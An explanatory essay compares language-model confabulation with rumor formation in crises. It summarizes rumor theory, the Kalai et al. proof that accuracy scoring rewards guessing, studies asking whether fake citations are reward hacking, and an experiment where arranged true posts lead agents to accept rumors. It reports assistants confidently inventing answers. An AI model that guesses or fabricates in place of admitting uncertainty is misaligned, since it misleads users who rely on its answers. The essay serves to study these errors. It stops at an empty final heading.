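# Model confabulation under uncertainty compared with rumor formation in crises

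## What rumors and confabulations are, and why they are compared

A rumor is an unverified claim that people pass on while they try to understand an uncertain situation. A confabulation, as some AI researchers use the word, is a specific and plausible falsehood that a language model itself produces when it lacks the knowledge to answer. In both cases, something that sounds right takes the place of missing facts. Research on rumors goes back to the 1940s and deals largely with crises. People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about crises as they unfold, so it is useful to know how much of that research also applies to the assistants' errors.

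In July 2025, flash floods killed more than 100 people in central Texas. On July 6, two days after the flooding began, a rumor spread that two girls had been found alive in a tree near the town of Comfort. Fu and Tuquero (2025), in *Reports of 2 girls rescued from a tree fueled false hope*, traced the story for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A volunteer clearing debris announced the rescue in a live Facebook video and later said the story came from state officers. The Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet, sent a reporter to Comfort, where 20 to 30 people told similar versions and a few led the reporter to the supposed site. The editor, Louis Amestoy, published the story without asking officials to confirm it, because they tended to hold information back until press conferences. A few hours later, the county sheriff told Amestoy that the rescue had never happened, and Amestoy retracted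 the article. According to KERA News' *An inspiring tale of 2 girls rescued in the Texas Hill Country* (2025), some people kept believing the story after the retraction.

The matching case from AI comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a Nature paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), who asked three assistants what the letters PGGB stand for. None of the assistants searched the web, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them said it did not know or asked where the letters came from.

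In both cases, someone wanted to know something, the facts were not available, and a detailed answer appeared anyway. But the people in Comfort talked to one another and settled on one story, while the assistants had no contact and invented three unrelated answers. Any explanation of both cases has to account for that difference.

### Rumor, misinformation and disinformation

Researchers don't require a rumor to be false, though in everyday speech the word usually implies it. The *Issues in Science and Technology* essay *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) describes rumors as unverified stories that spread from person to person through informal channels, often when official information is late. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) uses Jean-Noël Kapferer's definition of a rumor as information "not yet publicly confirmed by official sources or denied by them". By that definition, the Texas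 story would have been a rumor on July 6 even if the girls had been real.

Rumors are often a by-product of collective sensemaking, in which a group builds a shared account of an unclear event from partial evidence. Spiro and Starbird give the example of the Seattle windshield pitting epidemic. In the spring of 1954, residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields and began to look for a cause. They considered vandals, sand fleas, cosmic rays and fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week, people around Seattle, 90 miles away, were finding pits too, because they were now examining glass they had previously looked through. The rumors faded after scientists and local authorities refuted the main theories. *New Election, Same Old Story* (2026), a study of election rumors, still relies on the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's account, in which communities create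 rumors through conversation when they badly want information and have little that they trust.

Misinformation is false content, whether or not anyone means to mislead. Disinformation is false or misleading content planted or spread to deceive. An observer must know that a claim is wrong to call it misinformation, and must also know something about the motive behind it to call it disinformation. Early in a crisis, the observer may know neither. Spiro and Starbird give the example of the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak, and say that mislabeling potentially valid claims like this one damages public trust. The Texas story became misinformation once the sheriff had denied it. It is unclear whether it was ever disinformation. Amestoy later suspected that someone had baited the press, but KERA News identifies no such person.

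### Confabulation and hallucination

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, but the word's meaning varies from paper to paper. One common scheme, which *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* adopts, separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or from the documents supplied with the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The rest did not exclude answers in which the model openly expresses doubt. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said they had done so in their own work.

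Confabulation, the narrower term, comes from medicine, where it names a disorder, usually caused by brain damage, in which a patient produces false memories without intending to deceive. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) repeats an older description of it as "honest lying" and mentions a provoked form, which a question triggers. A language model has no injury and no personal past to misremember, so the medical explanation does not apply to it. AI researchers have borrowed only the outward pattern of filling a gap fluently and without deceit.

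Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, make the fullest case for borrowing the term. They concede that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both anthropomorphic analogies from psychiatry, but prefer "confabulation" for three reasons. First, it avoids the suggestion that models have senses or even consciousness, which "hallucination" carries because it refers to a disturbance of perception. Second, it is less stigmatizing for people with mental illness and signals the absence of malice. Third, healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct ordinary memories and supply details they have lost. Sui and colleagues argue more broadly that when people lack the information for a coherent account, they fill the gaps with a story, and that this is one of the ways they make sense of things. On this view, confabulation by models mirrors the same tendency and may have some value.

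To test the claim, they scored text from three collections of dialogue for narrativity, or how much a passage resembles a story, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hallucinated replies scored higher than truthful ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in the first, 0.658 against 0.561 in the second, and 0.655 against 0.638 in the third. This supports the claim less than it appears to, because people wrote the replies in the first collection, and the second mixes human replies with the output of GPT-2 and other early systems. Only the third consists of false replies from ChatGPT, and its gap is just 0.017. The study shows that invented replies tend to be somewhat more story-like, but not that models and people invent for the same reason.

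The definition of confabulation is also hard to apply, because nobody can see directly whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge. Kim and colleagues propose a behavioral test that puts the same question in many wordings, with varied instructions and settings but no added hints. If any version gets the right answer, the model had access to the fact, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from an experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. They call the error a confabulation only if every version fails and the model never expresses doubt. This label is provisional, because another wording might still succeed. About ten wordings are enough for fairly stable labels, but most of the papers in their audit did not vary the wording at all. Claims that a model "did not know"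 something therefore often rest on a single failed question. In an example from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that comes closer to what the test requires, a widely used chatbot gave three different incorrect titles for Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

Some writers reject both words. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports the argument that chatbots "bullshit", and Krueger and Osler (2025) add in *AI Gossip* that chatbots also gossip, with users and with other chatbots. Their claim is similar to the comparison with rumor, but they support it with philosophical argument rather than experiments.

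### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit the model to a very large body of writing so that it predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The model then works much like autocomplete on a phone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date is the natural continuation, so a pretrained model may supply one even if his birthday never appeared in its training text.

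Later training, for instance on people's ratings of the model's replies, turns the predictor into something that answers questions. Part of the aim is to make false statements rarer, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models as a result. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations to the statistics of pretraining and to tests that reward guessing over abstaining (declining to answer or saying "I don't know").

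Many assistants can also use retrieval, in which the system searches the web or a document store when a question comes in and the model uses the results to write its answer. Retrieval gives the model facts that its training text lacked, which matters a great deal for an event that began this morning. However, errors in the search results can also end up in the answer.

A false answer can therefore originate with the model or with a source it retrieves. In the PGGB case, the model invented the falsehood. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes a case of the second kind. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, a generated summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao counts this as a hallucination, but the system did not invent the story. It is a relayed falsehood, a false claim that an assistant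 retrieves from a source and repeats. The scheme of factuality and faithfulness would put the bee answer and the PGGB answers in the same class despite their different origins, because they all contradict the facts.

The Texas rumor could have become a relayed falsehood within hours. The Lead, The Kerrville Daily Times and The Economic Times all reported the rescue, so an assistant that searched the web before the retractions might have found three reports of it and no denial.

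Some errors take closer inspection to classify. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris. A model read posts that placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack, and later posts that reported his death. It concluded that Merabet was the first victim, which the posts had not established. If such a conclusion is false, it is a confabulation even though every source was accurate, because the model supplied the connection between them.

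### The case for the comparison and the evidence so far

The comparison raises the questions of whether rumor theory helps explain why assistants state falsehoods and whether the practices that crisis communicators use against rumors reduce false answers from assistants. Answering yes to one question would not settle the other, since a practice could work on software for reasons unrelated to its effect on people.

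Shao gives the main reason to doubt the first. Research on misinformation explains falsehoods by the biases, motivated reasoning or deceptive intent of the people behind them, but a language model has no beliefs to protect and no intent to mislead. Shao considers remedies such as fact-checking and prompts to think about accuracy insufficient here, because they often assume a communicator with intentions. Shao treats AI errors as a distinct form of misinformation that needs its own account, with a supply side and a demand side. Supply covers the limits of human knowledge, gaps in the training data, the opacity of the systems and weak checks on their output. Demand covers why users find the errors convincing, though Shao acknowledges that the persuasive power of a fluent, authoritative tone still needs empirical confirmation.

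The argument counts heavily against any theory that explains false claims by motive. It is weaker against Shibutani's account, which explains rumors largely by a shortage of reliable information, because a model can face that shortage too. The argument also applies poorly to falsehoods that a model relays. The bee story began as a human joke and later became a machine error, and when an assistant repeats a rumor, research on how people created that rumor applies directly. Shao also calls hallucinations structurally inevitable, whereas Kalai and colleagues attribute them to training objectives and incentives that developers could change. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the explanation should include the model's incentives as well as its missing information.

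Direct tests could decide more than arguments like these, but few exist. In the best-known formula in the field, proposed in the 1940s, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman held that a rumor's strength depends on the importance of the subject and the ambiguity of the evidence. No published study appears to have varied both to test the formula on language models. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) comes closest. It repeated Allport and Postman's retelling experiment with chains of 15 model agents and found that messages grew longer along the chain, whereas human retellings get shorter. However, the experiment examined how messages change when retold, and every agent had a complete message to pass on.

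Another experiment in the same paper tested conditions closer to ambiguity. Seven simulated participants gave the same answer before the model's turn, sometimes to questions the model could answer and sometimes to questions about the future that nobody could. GPT-4 never followed the group to a wrong answer on the answerable questions but followed it 99.9% of the time on the unanswerable ones. For Claude 2.0, the rates were 5.1% and 98.9%. But four of the seven models tested rarely followed the group in either condition, so missing knowledge did not reliably produce agreement with the crowd, even among models of that generation.

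More recent work addresses related questions. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, uses disaster research to interpret two incidents among AI agents and describes a false belief that agents passed on and agreed to without new evidence, but this is a case study of published records. Hu and colleagues ran a large experiment on gap-filling, an idea they derive from theories of how readers understand narratives. They showed 14 models sets of true posts about six real events, selected and ordered to suggest one of 1,090 rumors. Twelve of the models accepted the rumor in more than 65% of trials. Much of this was due to how the posts were arranged. For the Charlie Hebdo attack, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with a much simpler one. The experiment shows that a hostile author can lead models to fill gaps with rumors, but not how often models do so with ordinary news.

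## What rumor theories say about false claims in crises

### Importance times ambiguity

Allport and Postman began to study rumors because of the Second World War. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Americans told one another that the fleet was "wiped out", that Hawaii was in Japanese hands and that Washington was hiding the losses. In a 1945 paper that Schramm (1954) reprinted in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, the two psychologists attributed these stories to the attack's importance and ambiguity. The attack was important to nearly everyone because the mobilization that followed changed every citizen's life, and it was ambiguous because no one seemed certain how bad it had been, why it had happened or what would come next.

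They then wrote the idea as a formula, R ~ i × a. R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign ~ means "varies with", so the formula describes how R changes, not its absolute quantity.

Allport and Postman gave no units for importance or ambiguity, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people living below a damaged dam rate the importance of its condition at 8 out of 10, and that the evidence about it has an ambiguity of 9 out of 10. The product is 72. Engineers then inspect the dam and announce that the wall is sound but one gate is stuck. Importance stays at 8, ambiguity falls to 3, and the product falls to 24. If the engineers later answer every remaining question, ambiguity and the product both fall to zero, even though the dam matters as much as before.

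If Allport and Postman had added the two factors, the total would start at 17, fall to 11 after the first announcement and stop at 8 after the last one. A sum predicts that people will keep spreading rumors about a subject they fully understand because it matters to them. It also predicts rumors about unclear subjects that nobody cares about, such as the number of stones in the riverbed. A product rules out both because it is zero whenever either factor is zero. In *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a review of a century of rumor research, Donovan (2007) interprets the formula to mean that both factors must be present for a rumor to take hold.

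Multiplying also means the same announcement should reduce rumor more where more is at stake. For people in the next county, who rate the dam's importance at 2, the first announcement lowers the product from 18 to 6, a drop of 12, compared with 48 for people below the dam. If the factors were added instead, the drop would be 6 in both places.

Whether an update reduces ambiguity depends on why the evidence is ambiguous. According to Allport and Postman, evidence can be ambiguous because no authentic news arrives, because reports conflict and none is more credible than the others, or because people distrust the officials and censors who control the news. An announcement can supply missing news, but it does little for listeners who suspect the announcer of lying. In February 1942, President Roosevelt denied the Pearl Harbor rumors in a broadcast. Before the broadcast, 68% of about 200 college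 students thought the losses were greater than the official report admitted. Afterwards, about 44% of the students who knew of the speech still thought so.

### News that people make for themselves

Allport and Postman saw a rumor mainly as a message that loses accuracy as it passes from one person to the next, while Tamotsu Shibutani saw it as something a group composes. His *Improvised news* (1966) examines how people in a crisis arrive at an account they can act on. According to Donovan, one of its cases was talk among Japanese Americans in California's wartime internment camps.

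*Rumor*, an encyclopedia entry by Shibutani, describes how rumors form. Demand for news rises when an event interrupts ordinary life or people face a choice whose outcome they cannot foresee. Normally an authoritative source meets that demand. If censorship, broken communications or distrust keeps the supply too low, people turn to one another. They pool what they have seen and heard, speculate about the rest, and interpret all of it based on what they already take for granted. They challenge details that do not fit and add others that make the picture more convincing. The group settles on the version that seems most plausible, and once most members accept it, the remaining doubters come under pressure to agree. Acting on the story may then show whether it is true, though many rumors are never tested this way.

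Shibutani treated most rumors as honest attempts to understand an ambiguous situation, and his theory does not require anyone to have a bad memory or a bad character. Allport and Postman were much more pessimistic and called rumor "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct". Shibutani thought a rumor's accuracy depended on how excited people were. When excitement is mild, people talk to their usual acquaintances, judge reports critically and end up with something reasonably accurate. In a catastrophe they talk to anyone, relax their standards and accept stories that match the prevailing mood. Bored people pass on stories for entertainment without believing them.

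The two theories also define a shortage differently, since ambiguity is a property of the evidence, while a shortfall of news depends on both how much news people want and how much they get. Residents who receive a flood bulletin every hour can still be short of news if they want to know which streets are under water and the bulletins leave that out. Bulletins from a source that nobody trusts also add little to the supply of news.

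### Anxiety, belief and motives

Allport and Postman believed that people spread rumors partly to relieve emotional tension, but their formula has no term for emotion. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow added one. *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip* (Rosnow and Foster) summarizes the revised theory, in which people create and pass on rumors to cope with anxiety as well as uncertainty, and prefer rumors they find credible. *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications* (Steele, Smith and McBroom, 1999) lists the four resulting factors as importance, uncertainty, personal anxiety and belief in the rumor. Uncertainty here means doubt about what is happening or will happen. Anxiety is dread of a bad outcome, and a person can feel very uncertain without being very anxious, or the reverse.

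Anxiety affects whether people consider a rumor's truth before repeating it. According to Steele and colleagues' account of Rosnow's findings, very anxious people pass a rumor on whether or not it seems true, and people with little anxiety do not bother to examine it. Only moderately anxious people consider whether it is true and whether repeating it will make them look bad. Rosnow and Shibutani both expect critical judgment to be weakest in catastrophes. They disagree about calm conditions, because Shibutani expects mildly excited people to be careful, although his description of bored people is close to Rosnow's view.

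One very small direct test supports the anxiety factor. In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) told 24 college students that they would have to retake an exam orally. While they waited, half watched a classmate fail and the other half looked over easy sample questions. Those who had watched the failure repeated rumors more eagerly.

Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia have studied what people gain by passing rumors on. *Rumors*, an encyclopedia entry by DiFonzo, gives three motives. People may want to find facts so they can make sense of events or deal with a threat. They may want to improve a relationship, for instance by telling a colleague that they have heard good things about the colleague's university. Or they may want to protect their self-esteem, usually by belittling another group. Rumors tend to become more accurate among people intent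 on finding facts than among people with either of the other motives.

In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) say that rumors mainly help people make sense of ambiguity and manage threats, with friendship and entertainment as side benefits. A rumor can help people act on a threat, as when they hear that a dam is about to burst and leave town. It can also help them live with a threat they can do nothing about. Survivors of a tsunami, for example, may discuss at length why it hit their region so hard. In a study of university rumors that they cite, every rumor had consoling themes of this kind. A story can therefore be worth repeating even if it is useless as information, which a shortage of news alone does not explain.

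### Evidence, frames and forecasts

A shortage of evidence also does not explain why people settle on one story when several would fill the gap. Starbird's *Facts, Frames, and (Mis)interpretations* treats rumors as collective sensemaking, in which people interpret facts through frames, the ideas and expectations they bring to an event. If a rumor is a joint product of evidence and frame, it can go wrong because the evidence is false or because the frame does not fit.

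*Rumor* shows how a frame can mislead people whose evidence is real. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War had expected no resistance, and the Belgian Army's guerrilla tactics shocked them. They interpreted the attacks through what they believed about French irregular fighters in the war of 1870. Soon they were telling one another that Catholic priests were inciting the population to murder and that there were machine guns in the church towers. The soldiers were right that they were under attack, but their beliefs about the earlier war misled them about who was behind it.

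Spiro and Starbird turned much of this theory into a practical tool, the rumor threat framework, which they describe in their Issues in Science and Technology essay. It is meant to help election officials and other communicators judge early on which rumors are likely to spread widely. The user looks at three groups of dimensions:

- The underlying conditions include how uncertain the situation is and how far people trust official information.
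- The features of the rumor include its significance, novelty, familiarity, emotional force and supporting evidence.
- The system effects include the position of those who spread it in a social network and how easily others can take part.

In Spiro and Starbird's list of rumor factors, uncertainty and significance come from Allport and Postman, and trust comes from Shibutani. The list includes familiarity because repetition makes claims more believable, and novelty because rumors lose value as they age. Spiro and Starbird acknowledge that familiarity and novelty seem to contradict each other.

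Spiro and Starbird apply the framework to the Seattle windshield rumors of 1954, which rate high on uncertainty, significance, emotional force and participation, the last because drivers could inspect their own cars. They attribute the rumors' quick end to high trust in the authorities. They also score the COVID-19 pandemic, which had rumor-promoting conditions on every dimension. They already knew what had happened in both cases, so the cases illustrate the framework but don't test its forecasts. By 2023 they had shown the framework to a small number of election officials for comment, and they planned to evaluate training based on it in 2024.

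### Disputes about the theories

Researchers disagree about whether people are more likely to pass on a rumor when it is important. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, found that they are. They planted a rumor in a girls' school to explain why the principal had taken four students out of class. Where the girls were unclear about what was going on, the rumor spread far more and prompted far more speculation when the issue was important to them. But Steele and colleagues report that other researchers found people more willing to spread rumors they considered unimportant. They suggest this is because anyone who spreads an important rumor risks hostility if it proves false.

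Rosnow's belief factor partly reconciles the results. People pass on an important rumor if they believe it and hesitate if they don't, but they repeat trivial gossip freely in either case. Importance would then make people want to talk more but also make the consequences of being wrong worse, and the formula includes only the first effect. Some of the conflict may also come from measurement. Allport and Postman's i is the importance of the subject, not of a particular rumor about it, and Rosnow and Foster note that researchers have found importance hard to pin down.

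The formula as a whole has weaker support than its fame suggests. Shibutani wrote in *Rumor* that nobody had ever demonstrated the exact relationship. Rosnow and Foster add that Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's 1938 study of how people make predictions, not from rumor research. To show that importance and ambiguity multiply, an experiment would have to vary both and find that a change in ambiguity has more effect when importance is high, as in the dam example. Schachter and Burdick's result concerns importance where things were already unclear, so it cannot show whether the two factors multiply.

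The predicted drop also depends on the rating scale. If the ratings for the dam ran from 1 to 11 instead of from 0 to 10, the same situation would give 9 × 10 = 90 before the first announcement and 9 × 4 = 36 after it. The predicted drop would be 60% instead of two thirds, and the product could never reach zero. A true test of multiplication needs scales on which zero means no importance or no ambiguity, which questionnaires do not automatically provide.

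Shibutani replied that the formula still identifies the right variables. This weaker claim has better evidence, at least for ambiguity. Steele and colleagues report that people pass on rumors more often the more uncertain the situation is. Spiro and Starbird use the formula similarly, to decide what to check for. It is safest to read the formula as a claim about which conditions matter, and to treat the idea that they multiply as a hypothesis.

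A more basic objection is that many rumors spread even when information is plentiful. Donovan argues that the people who discuss a rumor often create the ambiguity themselves. In 1969 a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died in a car accident three years earlier and that a double had taken his place. McCartney was alive, so good evidence was available. A study by Suczek that Donovan describes found that people were not working together to solve the puzzle. Believers and skeptics had settled into fixed camps, and debunking only added to the story of a cover-up. Donovan saw something similar in online discussions of a false story about child kidnappers in shopping malls. When skeptics asked why no newspaper had covered the kidnappings, believers replied that the mall's managers had paid everyone to keep quiet, which made the rumor harder to refute.

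Hostility was common in the wartime rumors too. Allport and Postman's paper classed 66% of 1,000 rumors collected across the United States in 1942 as hostile to some group, such as the Army, the country's allies or a minority, and 25% as expressions of fear. Knopf, another researcher Donovan discusses, studied rumors during the American urban riots of the late 1960s and concluded that much of the ambiguity came from the racial conflict itself. On this view, people start with a hostile belief, and the rumor supplies a claim that fits it.

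Defenders of the older theories can answer that those theories covered more than a lack of information. Allport and Postman counted conflicting reports and distrust as sources of ambiguity, and Shibutani's shortage is a shortage of news that people trust. More news may even make things worse, since, as Donovan notes in citing Rosnow and Fine, a free and divided press can add to confusion when its sources contradict one another. Fine (2007), in *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society*, adds that people who distrust institutions may still trust their fellow citizens. They also judge a new claim by the beliefs they already hold, and often do not look closely at one that seems "too good to be false". A claim that seems absurd in one community can therefore be plausible in another with different beliefs.

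This answer works, but it makes the theory harder to test. If any doubt people bring to an event counts as ambiguity, then every rumor proves there was ambiguity, and no observation could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning only by measuring doubt separately, ideally before the rumor appears.

The sensemaking theories can explain why people take up a deliberate lie without explaining why someone made it up. DiFonzo and Bordia mention a man who confessed on a radio program to falsely telling people that his boss had herpes, a story that stayed in circulation for two years or more. He was angry and was not looking for facts, so a wish to protect his self-image explains the lie better than a shortage of news does. People who heard the rumor may have repeated it for other reasons, including that they believed it. Shibutani thought propagandists had limited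 power because people change a planted story as they discuss it, until it becomes whatever the target group finds plausible.

### The conditions the theories name

Together, the theories identify five conditions that favor rumors: ambiguity, importance, anxiety, distrust of official sources, and exchange between people. Ambiguity is a property of the evidence, while importance and anxiety depend on the people facing it. These three can vary separately. For example, the result of a cup final is uncertain and matters greatly to fans, but few dread it as they would a flood. Distrust involves both the evidence and the people, because people who distrust official sources have information they are unwilling to use.

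Unlike the other four, exchange requires more than one person. DiFonzo and Bordia make it part of the definition, since an idea that stays in one person's mind is not a rumor, and Allport and Postman took it for granted when they defined R as the amount of rumor in circulation. Shibutani's theory explains rumors mainly through exchange. By talking, people pool what they know, throw out details that do not fit and settle on a single story. Someone guessing alone could still produce a false account, but nobody else would have challenged it, added to it or agreed to it.

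## Why models answer without knowledge, and how that compares with rumor theory

A language model answering from memory is in much the same position as a person guessing alone. Kalai and colleagues' theory explains how pretraining and tests that reward guessing each lead to false answers.

### Why true training text still leads to errors

A model trained only on true text does not necessarily make errors. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the theory describes two models that never do. One answers "I don't know" to everything, and the other recites passages from its training text. Both fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the text that people write, including text the model has not seen. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to prove that a model that does this task well will still produce errors.

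Their proof compares writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. Let V be the set of valid statements on some subject and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. Half the items in a test come from the training text, and the other half are false statements picked evenly from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A probability above 1/|E| counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower counts as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

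error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

If the model misjudges 10% of the test and the last two terms are small, at least about 20% of what it writes on the subject will be false.

The factor of 2 comes from counting two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a false statement. Half the test is spread evenly over |E| false statements, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model gives any false statement it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes that statement more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The second mistake is rejecting a true statement because the model gave it a low probability. In total, a well-fitted model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Nearly all the low-probability statements it could write are false, so most of those it does write are false too.

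The last step relies on calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. δ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little weight overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions. |V|/|E| is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

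How often a model errs therefore depends on how hard the judging is. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Letter counting also follows a rule, but models process text in tokens instead of letters, which makes the task hard for them. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Birthdays have no pattern to learn. OpenAI compares the problem to sorting pet photos by the pet's birthday, which no algorithm could do.

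### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues derive a bound on the error rate for facts without a pattern. They use Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of items that occur in it exactly once. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model still names a date for such people about as often as the training text does, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. The model should therefore be wrong on about 20% of birthdays.

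The supplement by Kalai and colleagues proves this with a simple device. A model's output cannot depend on answers that its training text never contained, so the proof treats those answers as random draws made after training ends. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that occur once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the birthday example, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5 points, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 18%. With only one million statements, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%. The rule that 20% of facts seen once means 20% errors therefore applies only to very large training texts. Kalai and colleagues also construct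 a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about s, so no one could raise the bound much in this setting.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it can explain. It assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each question has one correct answer unrelated to the answer to any other question, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Real text does contain falsehoods, which should lead to more errors. Most importantly, the bound applies to calibrated models, which are mainly those that have had only pretraining. Kalai and colleagues expect later training to break the calibration, because an assistant that abstains whenever it is unsure no longer matches the text it learned from. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

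An earlier theorem by Kalai and Santosh Vempala did not cover questions or abstention. One version of it also gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements, as *Innovation* (2026) points out.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship in simple models that choose each item of a statement based only on the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and controlled the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase is about half what the 20% rule suggests, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it.

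Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. False statements fell by up to 40%, and the drop was significant in six of eight configurations. This supports the theory's claim that calibration and truthfulness can conflict, although Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, were the paper's reviewers.

The bound is a minimum, and error rates sometimes exceed it for other reasons. People mention published books and articles repeatedly, on personal pages and in other publications, so few references should appear only once in training. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

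### Why guessing survives later training

Developers try to remove false statements after pretraining, but they usually judge the result by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. A correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. For example, a model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

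"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. On its 10-point scale, an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

Accuracy measures only the share of right answers, so it treats a wrong answer the same as declining to answer. Two OpenAI models were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The second, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. Although o4-mini was more accurate, GPT-5-mini would score higher if graders deducted even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer.

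An error penalty, the points a wrong answer costs compared with abstaining, changes when a guess is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct and L the penalty. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

and the score for abstaining is 0. Answering is better when p − L + pL > 0, or p(1 + L) > L. Dividing by 1 + L gives the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

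If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above a threshold set by the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the threshold is 0%, so any guess that might be right is worthwhile. A penalty of one point raises the threshold to 50%, three points to 75%, and nine points to 90%.

Suppose a model is 60% confident and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain, even though its answer is more likely right than wrong. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. An examiner can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 0.75 points for abstaining.

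No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than overestimating how many people an elevator can carry. Users rarely tell an assistant how much harm a mistake would do, though in an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models generally abstained more when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering.

Accuracy scoring mathematically favors guessing, but this doesn't show that it caused the guessing seen in today's assistants. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for such an effect in twelve open-weight model versions, some only pretrained and others trained further. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, invented citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% in the others. Asking for sources sharply increased invented citations in the further-trained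 versions, but not in the pretrained ones. A scorer that Naboulsi trained on surface features, without checking whether the sources existed, rated the further-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

This fits the incentive explanation, but Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The models may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question. The low rate in pretrained models does not contradict the bound, since a model that gives few citations has few chances to invent one.

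### Signs of missing knowledge inside models

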